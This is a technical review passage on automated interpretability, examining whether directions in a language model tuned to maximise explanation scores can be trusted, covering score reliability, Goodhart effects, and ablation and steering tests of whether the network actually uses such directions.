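Research on activation explanations also suggests what an explanation term might do to an SAE. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training on reconstruction makes descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but adds more unsupported details, partly because the reward depends on a single reconstructed vector. Suppose one description fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess by squared distance is (0, 0) in both cases, with the same error, so both descriptions get the same reward. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations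 that fit a description. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

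## How far can the score be trusted once it is the target?

A direction can score high even if its explanation is poor. The score may depend on things other than the explanation, such as which texts the researcher samples, and optimisation may raise the score through these instead of improving the match between direction and explanation. Most research on the reliability of explanation scores concerns sparse autoencoder features, which are not tuned to match an explanation. It can identify weaknesses in the score, but not how much they would inflate the scores of directions tuned with Gao's algorithm.

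### High scores in networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with random weights. Some models had Pythia's weights from before training. For others, the researchers drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and either replaced the trained token embeddings too or kept them. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, and the researchers scored most of the explanations by fuzzing.

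In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

As a control, the researchers gave each token a fresh random embedding every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent effect on the activations. Scores then fell to about chance. A feature therefore has to respond consistently to the text to score well, but the network need not have learned anything.

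Random weights can preserve information about the input. Suppose a token's embedding is a sum of features, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives f₁Wd₁ + f₂Wd₂ + …, which has the same features at the same strengths along new directions. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to increase it.

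The features were simpler in the random networks. The researchers measured this by taking the texts that activated a feature most and calculating pₜ, the share of the feature's total activation that fell on token t. The entropy of these shares, −Σ pₜ ln pₜ, is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and ln 8, about 2.1, if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it stayed lower, and the features with the lowest entropy tended to have the highest scores. Only the trained model had features that scored well while being active on many different tokens.

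One feature in an untrained network was most active at "trainers", whether the text was about tennis clubs, running shoes or medical simulators. Its explanation began by describing people who train others, although the feature was probably responding to the word alone. The study covered only Pythia models, and its conclusion concerns only average scores. That conclusion is compatible with SAEs finding more complex features in trained networks.

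### How much a score depends on the sample

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a feature keeps its score when a researcher changes something that should not matter. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment, and varied the source of the texts, the random draw of texts, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, one at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

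ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance within features is how much a feature's score varies from one repetition to the next. If the variance is 0.04 between features and 0.01 within them, the ICC is 0.8, and differences in score mostly reflect differences between features. The researchers treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
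|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

A feature's simulation score on one draw of ten texts barely predicted its score on the next. The draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 percent. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. Much of this variation was not visible in average scores. For example, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four sources of text.

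A low ICC across sources is not always a fault, since a feature for programming code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text. The simulation result may not apply well to OpenAI's method, because the paper describes simulation as predicting an activation for each token, but the prompt it prints asks for one number per text. The researchers also used only one scorer and one layer of each model.

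Random error of this kind can't explain the gap between 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for tuned directions, because it mostly averages out over many units. It matters more when a researcher picks the best direction from several. Suppose the directions' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the random error has one of 0.2. The ICC is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so a direction that scores 0.3 above average on one draw would be expected to score only 0.06 above average on the next. Scores also tend to be inflated, by a smaller amount, whenever the algorithm keeps the better-scoring of two explanations.

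### Scoring without the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well simple rules could score using only information about how a test was put together. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's data, GPT-4's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real ones. Predicting 1 for every token in the five top texts and 0 for every token in the random ones gave 0.227, and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. Predicting each text's true average activation at every token gave 0.288. GPT-4 had neither piece of information, so its score did not come from using them, but a simulator that had either one could beat that score on these texts without knowing anything about individual tokens.

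Chen therefore divides the correlation into a part from within texts and a part from between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between text averages, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. The correlation between the real and simulated text averages is r_b, and r_w is the correlation between the real and simulated activations after subtracting their respective text averages. If the simulator predicts the same value throughout each text, the first term is zero and the score cannot exceed η. In the earlier example of a direction with activations 8, 10, 8, 10 in one text and 0, 2, 0, 2 in another, η² is 16/17, so a simulator that ignored the individual tokens could still score 0.97.

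In fuzzing tests, the number of marked tokens can give away the answer more directly. In Neuronpedia's stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small, texts that activated a feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that only counted the marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanation. The rule required knowing how many marks the non-activating texts had, but a version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

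However, the language models do not seem to have relied on the marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of text had similar marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the Llama scorer's barely changed.

Chen tested whether a simulator uses the explanations by shuffling them so that features received the wrong ones. The experiment used new passages for 49 features, with each feature's strongest activation at a random position. The main simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 when it had the right explanations and 0.013 when it had the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from within texts.

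The length of the passages also affected the score. For 43 of the features, Jev scored 0.084 higher on passages of 17 tokens than on passages of 64, perhaps because a longer passage gives the simulator more chances to predict activity where there is none. Scores from passages of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even for the same features and simulator. Placing the strongest activation in the centre changed the score by less than 0.01.

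Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test for such errors also failed to detect a cue that Chen had planted.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An explanation score reflects both how well the explanation fits and errors in the measurement, so searching for the highest score favours errors that raise it as well as good explanations. Some errors are accidents of the sample and disappear on new texts. Others come from the simulator or the design of the test, and a direction that scores well because of them will keep its high score on new texts.

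For example, tuning could turn a direction that depends on context into one that detects a single word. Suppose a direction is active at "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the explanation is correct, but the simulator predicts activity at every "stop". If 100 of 10,000 tokens are "stop" and 20 of those follow "don't" or "won't", the score is about 0.45. The direction step fits the simulator's mistake by adding weight to neurons that are active at "stop" in any context. If the layer has a direction that is equally active at every "stop" and nowhere else, the score rises to 1, but the direction loses the dependence on context that made it interesting. The explainer can then accurately shorten the explanation to "the word stop".

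Two results that did not involve tuning give some evidence that high scores favour simple units. OpenAI described most of the GPT-2 neurons that scored at least 0.8 as not very interesting, and low-entropy features scored best in the random networks that Heap and colleagues studied.

Tuning could also move directions towards broad topics. A sum of many neurons that are each active at different words in legal documents can be active throughout those documents. This raises η, the highest score possible for a simulator that recognises only the kind of text. If half the variance were between texts, η would be √0.5 ≈ 0.71, almost the same as the tuned directions' average score. The reported score combines the correlation between texts with the correlation within them, so it does not rule this out.

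Repeated tuning favours features that the simulator can predict easily, such as digits, capital letters or names of months. Explanations of these features may be accurate but cover little of the layer's activity.

### When the explainer and simulator share a misreading

GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, so it could interpret a phrase in the same unusual way in both roles. For example, it might explain a direction as "formal language" and then, as the simulator, predict activity mainly at legal terms. A person might expect the direction to respond to academic papers and polite letters as well. The direction step would fit the direction to GPT-4's predictions, and the next set of top texts would contain even more legal terms. The score would rise even though the explanation would still mislead people.

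Atkinson and Feucht use "steganography" for an extreme version of this, in which explanations work for the simulator but not for people. To detect it, OpenAI checked that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, but the check seems to have covered only neurons. Atkinson and Feucht discuss the check as part of the scoring method and mention no human test of the tuned directions. OpenAI's contributions list credits Steven Bills with all the experiments that used contractors' judgements, and Leo Gao with all those on finding directions.

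A similar check on directions would help, but people's preference for an explanation is weak evidence of shared understanding. They may prefer "formal language" to a worse explanation and still be wrong about which texts the direction responds to.

The explainer and simulator can't learn a private code because GPT-4's weights stay fixed. Gao's algorithm can only favour phrases according to how GPT-4 already interprets them. Simulators trained on activations carry a greater risk. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's short excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 with explanations, but the same network trained without them still scored 0.438 because it had learned to recognise typical active tokens.

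Rewording an explanation partly tests whether the simulator responds to its meaning. Van der Ben and colleagues found encouragingly high ICCs for paraphrases. However, they used Gemini Flash both to write the paraphrases and to score them, and they acknowledge that shared biases may have made the scores look too stable.

### Other metrics that became targets

The clearest demonstration of Goodhart's law for explanations involves a different kind, which highlights the words that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. One score, comprehensiveness, measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when those words are deleted. *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks* describes a program that recognises texts with missing words and changes the classifier's confidence only on those. The program raised one highlighting method's comprehensiveness score on movie reviews from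 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlighted words for intact reviews. With the program, randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, higher than any real method did without it.

The researchers designed this program to defeat the metric, and it worked by changing the classifier's behaviour on unnatural texts. Gao's algorithm can't do this, because it leaves the network unchanged, measures activations on ordinary text, and adjusts only the weights of one direction. The study shows that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation, but it doesn't show that gradient ascent on a correlation would find a comparable loophole.

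*Optimizing Explanations*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Tadesse and colleagues, studies a case without a deliberate attack. The researchers used evaluation metrics as loss functions for explanations that rate the importance of a model's inputs. When they kept the same measure of faithfulness and changed only the measure of robustness, the resulting explanations could differ greatly. Some were inconsistent between individual points even though they achieved the intended trade-off. The researchers attribute this to metrics that judge a whole set of explanations at once and don't limit the error at any one point.

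The explanation score also combines all tokens into one number. Suppose a direction is equally active at 110 of 1,000 tokens, 100 of them about music and 10 about tax, and the simulator predicts only the music tokens. The correlation is 0.95, although the explanation is wrong every time the text is about tax. Huang and colleagues judged OpenAI's explanations more strictly, taking each as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

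A tuned direction has less room for inconsistency than the explanations in the workshop paper, because the same weights apply to every token. Tuning cannot create a separate exception for each text, at least when there are many more texts than weights.

### Tests for a tuned direction

No single test covers all these failures.

| Possible failure | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The direction overfits the scored texts | Score it on unseen texts | The score falls sharply |
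| The direction fits one simulator's habits | Use a simulator from another model family | The score falls more than it does for neurons |
| The explanation is too general | Give the simulator other directions' explanations | The score stays high |
| The direction detects single tokens | Predict each activation from that token's average | These predictions do as well as the explanation |
| The direction detects only a topic | Calculate the correlation within texts, r_w | r_w is close to zero |
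| The network did not need to learn anything | Tune directions in an untrained copy | Scores and explanations are similar |
| The models share a misreading | Ask people to predict activations from the explanation | People do much worse than the simulator |

Unseen passages from the same collection may be too similar to the ones used for tuning. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. A researcher who tuned a direction on web pages could also test it on fiction or code, though the direction may genuinely behave differently there.

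A new simulator may give lower scores because it is worse at the task. In Chen's experiment with new passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 41 percent lower than Jev with the same explanations, even though nobody had tuned those features to suit either model. Rescoring both neurons and tuned directions with the same two simulators would show how much of a drop to expect without tuning.

Chen proposes that the correct explanation should score higher than the best rule that ignores explanations, and that a shuffled explanation should not. This test is harder to pass when the shuffled explanation is similar to the correct one. Shuffling cannot detect a misreading shared by the explainer and simulator, because their interpretation may still be specific to the direction.

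The per-token averages have to come from different texts than those used for scoring. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar comparison in OpenAI's work on neurons, which used a table of a neuron's average activation for each token. If such a table predicts a tuned direction's activations almost perfectly, an explanation like "the word stop" is probably better than one about commands or refusals.

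An untrained copy of GPT-2 should have weights of about the same size as the trained model's, as in two of Heap and colleagues' versions. High scores in this copy would not mean the explanations are false, because a random network can have a direction that reliably detects one word.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that scores repeated over several random draws have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.5, and that the top-ranked features overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. The ICC threshold could be misleading for tuned directions. If the directions all score close to 0.7, the variance between them is small, so the ICC can be low even if each score barely changes. The variation in each direction's score across draws would be easier to interpret.

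Human rating is the only check in the table that does not depend on a language model's interpretation of the explanation, but raters also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues describe existing crowdsourced tests as noisy and costly, and propose using a model to select the most informative inputs for people to rate. For tuned directions, good candidates would be texts on which two simulators disagree and texts with moderate activations. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that explanations requiring specialist knowledge may need expert raters. For example, someone unfamiliar with contract law could misjudge an accurate explanation that refers to it.

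## Does the network use a direction that fits its explanation?

A tuned direction could pass every test in the last section and still have no effect on the network's output. The explanation score compares simulated activations with real ones, and neither depends on what later layers do. Huang and colleagues distinguish between information that a network encodes and information that it uses, and a correlation can show only that the information is encoded.

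### A direction that later layers ignore

Suppose two neurons in an MLP layer respond both to musical instruments and to whether a noun is plural.

| | violin | violins | table | tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A + B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| A − B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the explanation "musical instruments", the direction A + B scores 1. But the layer's output weights might add Au to the residual stream and subtract Bu, where u is some vector. The MLP's output would then be (A − B)u, which depends only on whether the noun is plural. Later layers would get no information about music from this MLP, although they might still get it from the layer's input, which the residual stream also carries forward.

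Real layers can have many such directions. GPT-2 XL maps the activations of 6,400 neurons in a layer to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so changes along at least 4,800 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the residual stream. Gao's algorithm does not steer the optimiser away from these directions.

### Scoring by ablation

OpenAI's ablation score replaces a unit's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the network's predictions change. Let m(x) be the network's probabilities for the next token at each position in the text x. Let m(x, n = s(x)) be the same probabilities when unit n has its simulated activations, and m(x, n = μ) when it has its mean activation at every token. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

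1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))],

where E is the average over texts and AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence averaged over token positions. For two probability distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, this divergence is

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ).

It is zero when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no outcome in common.

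For example, suppose only two tokens can come next and the network gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Replacing the unit's activation with its mean changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, a divergence of 0.102. Replacing it with the simulated activation gives 0.8 and 0.2, a divergence of 0.010. The ablation score is 1 − 0.010/0.102 ≈ 0.90. A score of 0 means the simulation preserves the output only as well as the mean does, and a negative score means it does worse.

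The simulated activations need the right scale before they go into the network, which the correlation ignores. Small changes to an activation produce a divergence roughly proportional to the square of the change. If the unit also influences the output equally at every token, the ablation score is approximately

1 − E[(s − a)²] / E[(a − μ)²].

If s is scaled and shifted to fit the real activations as closely as possible, this equals r², which is about 0.52 for the tuned directions and 0.02 for the neurons in layer 10. If s is instead given the same mean and spread as the real activations, it equals 2r − 1, which is 0.44 for the directions and −0.71 for the neurons.

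The ablation score gives more weight to the tokens where a unit matters more to the network. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable proxy for the ablation score, but the units in that finding had not been tuned to raise their correlation.

The ablation score is a ratio, so a unit can score high even if it has little effect on the output. If replacing the unit with its mean barely changes the output, a simulation that removes 90 percent of that small change still scores 0.9. For the direction A + B, both divergences are zero, so the score is undefined. To tell whether the network uses a direction, a researcher therefore also needs the ratio's denominator, which measures how much the output changes when the direction's activation is replaced with its mean.

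The ablation score takes more compute than the correlation. One run of the subject model on a text gives the real activations of all the neurons, but ablation takes two further runs per text for each neuron. With ten texts per neuron, GPT-2 XL would need about six million extra runs, and units with small effects would need more texts for a reliable measurement.

### Changing only one component

To ablate a direction θ of length one, a researcher can change the layer's activations to

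a′(x) = a(x) + [ŝ(x) − θᵀa(x)]θ,

where ŝ(x) is the rescaled simulated activation. The direction's activation becomes ŝ(x), and everything at right angles to θ stays the same. In the example, replacing the activation of A + B with its mean changes (3, 3) at "violin" to (2, 2) and (4, 2) at "violins" to (3, 1). A − B keeps its values of 0 and 2, so the output does not change.

Ablating an SAE feature needs an extra control, because the SAE's reconstruction error also affects the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edited reconstruction with an unedited one. The formula for a tuned direction leaves the rest of the activation vector unchanged, so it does not introduce this error.

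Ablation has a different problem when θ uses some neurons only to cancel unwanted features. In the earlier example of uncorrelated features f and g, neuron P was f + g, neuron Q was g, and the best direction for f was P − Q. When f rises by 1, only P changes. But to raise P − Q by 1, the ablation formula raises P by ½ and lowers Q by ½. If later layers read g from Q, the ablation disturbs g as well as f.

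A researcher could instead move the activations along Σθ, which describes how each neuron varies with the direction's activation:

a′(x) = a(x) + [ŝ(x) − θᵀa(x)] Σθ / (θᵀΣθ).

In the example, this changes only P. After a full direction step, Σθ is proportional to c, the vector of each neuron's covariance with the simulated activations. The two-class version of c is the difference in means. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the difference in means steered Gemma better than a linear probe did. The drawback is that other features correlated with the direction also move, and they may cause any effect. Running both versions would show how much the choice matters.

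### Tests of GPT-4's explanations of neurons

Huang and colleagues tested what OpenAI's neurons respond to and what they do. For the first, observational test, they sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for words that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fitted the explanation.

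On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and 50 percent of the phrases that activated them fitted the explanations. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, while OpenAI's explanations mainly describe strong activations.

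The researchers also fitted weighted sums of neurons to each explanation, which resembles tuning a direction with very few weights. On sentences not used for fitting, 16 neurons with similar explanations reached an F1 of 0.73, but 16 random neurons from a layer reached 0.69. Almost any small group of neurons therefore contains enough information to recognise these concepts fairly well. This is a reason not to conclude that the network uses a direction just because the direction fits an explanation well.

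For the interventional test, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on a concept and that GPT-2 XL always gets right. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They measured how often such swaps had the expected effect in tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. These concepts cover about 80,000 of the neurons' explanations.

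They found no task on which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, so they swapped groups of neurons. Groups chosen by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random groups on most tasks. For numbers, the GPT-4 groups did better than random groups but far worse than groups chosen by a simple rule, which ranked neurons by how much more active they were on the concept's words than on other words. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

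That rule's success is mildly encouraging for tuned directions, because the direction step also rewards activity that matches a concept. But the researchers could separately change 1,280 neurons, or 20 percent of a layer. Replacing one direction's activation changes a single number, so it may have much less effect.

### Replacing a whole layer

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced thousands of units at once. They trained a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder had 32,768 units, of which 32 were active at a time. They used Llama 3 8B to predict each unit's activation from its explanation and the text, then fed these predictions back into Pythia.

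Llama predicted high activations far too often, so its predictions first had to be corrected. Replacing every unit's activation with the corrected prediction harmed Pythia's own predictions about as much as setting the transcoder's output to zero. Pythia then performed like a version of itself that had seen only 10 to 15 percent of its training data. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

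False positives were the main reason. Llama correctly recognised only about 80 percent of the inactive units. Even at 99 percent, it would have wrongly activated about 330 units, ten times as many as should be active. The correction removed many false positives, but also many correct predictions. This problem would not arise with a single tuned direction, since the rest of the layer would keep its real activations. The experiment took 327 million predictions for 10,000 prompts, which makes it impractical as a routine score.

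### Can a vague explanation be tested?

Huang and colleagues argue that the ambiguity of English is part of the problem. One of GPT-4's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether this includes question marks. More than 30 percent of the explanations contain the vague phrase "related to". An explanation about pizza and related food could cover Italian food in general, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Readers of these explanations cannot resolve such ambiguities by asking what the speaker meant, as people can in conversation.

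One reply is that some vague explanations are still better than others. Suppose a unit is active only at full stops, and a text of 200 tokens has eight full stops, two question marks and ten commas. If the simulator, given the explanation above, predicts activity only at full stops, the explanation scores 1. If it also predicts activity at question marks, the explanation scores 0.89. The explanation "punctuation" scores 0.61, so the more specific explanation ranks higher in either case.

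Ranking also avoids assuming that a unit has one correct explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* rejects that assumption for many neurons, because some are polysemantic and others respond to things that are hard to put into words, such as graphical patterns. Huang and colleagues' interventional measure can rank two explanation methods by comparing the neurons each selects for a concept.

This reply is enough for choosing between explanations or tuning a direction to fit one. It doesn't help someone who needs to know whether editing the network will affect question marks. They would have to test that directly.

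### Describing what a unit does to the output

An explanation can also describe a unit's effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about bidding and competition and promotes the word "war", as in "bidding war" or "trade war". An explanation would have to draw on both the activating texts and the promoted words to cover when the feature is active and what it does.

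The researchers tried two ways to describe a unit's effects. VocabProj multiplies the unit's output vector by the vocabulary matrix, as ROTATE does, and gives an explainer the tokens that the unit promotes or suppresses most. TokenChange amplifies the unit while the model reads 32 random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits change most. Both methods take much less computation than searching a large corpus for texts that activate the unit.

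To test a description against inputs, a language model wrote one set of sentences that should activate the unit and another set that should not. The description passed if the first set had the higher average activation. To test it against outputs, the researchers amplified the unit while the network continued prompts such as "I think that". A judge then chose which of three sets of continuations matched the description, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test.

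| Source of the description | Gemma 2 2B SAE features: inputs | Outputs | Llama 3.1 8B neurons: inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 57 | 49 | 86 | 37 |
| Transluce's descriptions | n/a | n/a | 90 | 39 |
| VocabProj | 50 | 57 | 71 | 46 |
| TokenChange | 45 | 55 | 74 | 44 |
| All three methods' descriptions joined | 58 | 67 | 85 | 45 |

The Gemma features come from the residual stream, and the joined descriptions leave out Transluce's. Transluce selected its descriptions by simulation score, and they did best on inputs but barely beat guessing on outputs. Selecting for an explanation score therefore did little to find descriptions of how these neurons affect outputs. This is evidence about choosing descriptions, not about tuning directions.

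Output-based descriptions did not always do better. For SAE features in Llama's residual stream, explanations from activating texts passed the output test 72 percent of the time, the same as TokenChange and more than VocabProj. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also say that the output test is fairly noisy and that their methods may work less well for features that are hard to express in words, such as a token's position.

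Paulo and colleagues measured the same difference with an intervention score. A language model reads text that the subject model generated with and without the intervention, and the score is how much more probable the explanation becomes:

S = E[log p(z | i)] − E[log p(z | g)].

Here z is the explanation, i is text generated during the intervention, and g is ordinary text from the same prompts. In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple explanation.

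Conversely, a tuned direction could have a clear explanation of its inputs but an obscure effect. Applying VocabProj to such a direction would take little computation. If a "musical instruments" direction promoted musical words, that would suggest the network uses it for music. If it promoted other words, the explanation could still be right about the inputs, as with the feature for bidding and war.

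### Are more explainable units better for steering?

Steering is a practical way to test whether a unit affects what a model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored each SAE's interpretability with a detection test and its steering performance with Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance, Kendall's τ, was 0.298. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that rank in the same order on both measures, minus the share that rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.298 means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was 0.54 for very sparse SAEs, with about 50 features active per token, and slightly negative, though not significantly, for those with 520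 or more.

The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, this selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its gain from it was −0.069, not clearly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. This goes further than their result, because they compared interpretability with the percentage gain in steering score, not with the final score. An SAE that already steers well starts from a higher score, so the same improvement is a smaller percentage. They also compared whole SAEs, so their result does not show whether the more explainable features within one SAE steer better.

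### Adding output effects to the tuning

Apparently no one has published results from any of these tests on directions tuned for explanation scores. OpenAI's contributions list credits Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing with experiments on ablation scoring, and Gao with separate experiments on directions. Atkinson and Feucht report only a top-and-random score for the directions. Huang and colleagues studied neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied neurons and SAE features, and Wang and colleagues studied SAEs.

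The objective could include output effects, however. One way that takes little compute would be to tune a direction v in the MLP's output instead of its neuron activations. If W is the matrix that produces this output, then vᵀ(Wa) = (Wᵀv)ᵀa, so the method can still find any direction of the form θ = Wᵀv. This excludes directions whose effects on the residual stream cancel out completely. In the example with violins and tables, only A − B remains, and its correlation with "musical instruments" is zero.

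A direction in GPT-2 XL would then have 1,600 weights to fit instead of 6,400. With 12,800 scored tokens, the typical correlation with shuffled labels would fall from 0.71 to 0.35. The stored activations would still be enough. But a change that reaches the residual stream may not affect the output, because later layers may not use it.

To reward an effect on the final output, a researcher could maximise

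ρ(θ) + γD(θ),

where ρ(θ) is the explanation score, D(θ) is the average divergence when the direction's mean replaces its activation, and γ sets the balance. The gradient of D passes through the later layers, so every optimiser step requires running part of the subject model forwards and backwards. ReFT-r1 already trains directions with a gradient of this kind, though it starts from texts about a chosen concept. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest training SAEs directly for how well their features control a model.

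D increases with any effect, including one unrelated to the explanation. If γ is too large, the optimiser will favour directions whose removal disrupts the model most. Paulo and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their intervention score by comparing only interventions that change the output by the same amount. Tuning could likewise maximise the explanation score among only those directions whose effect meets a fixed minimum.
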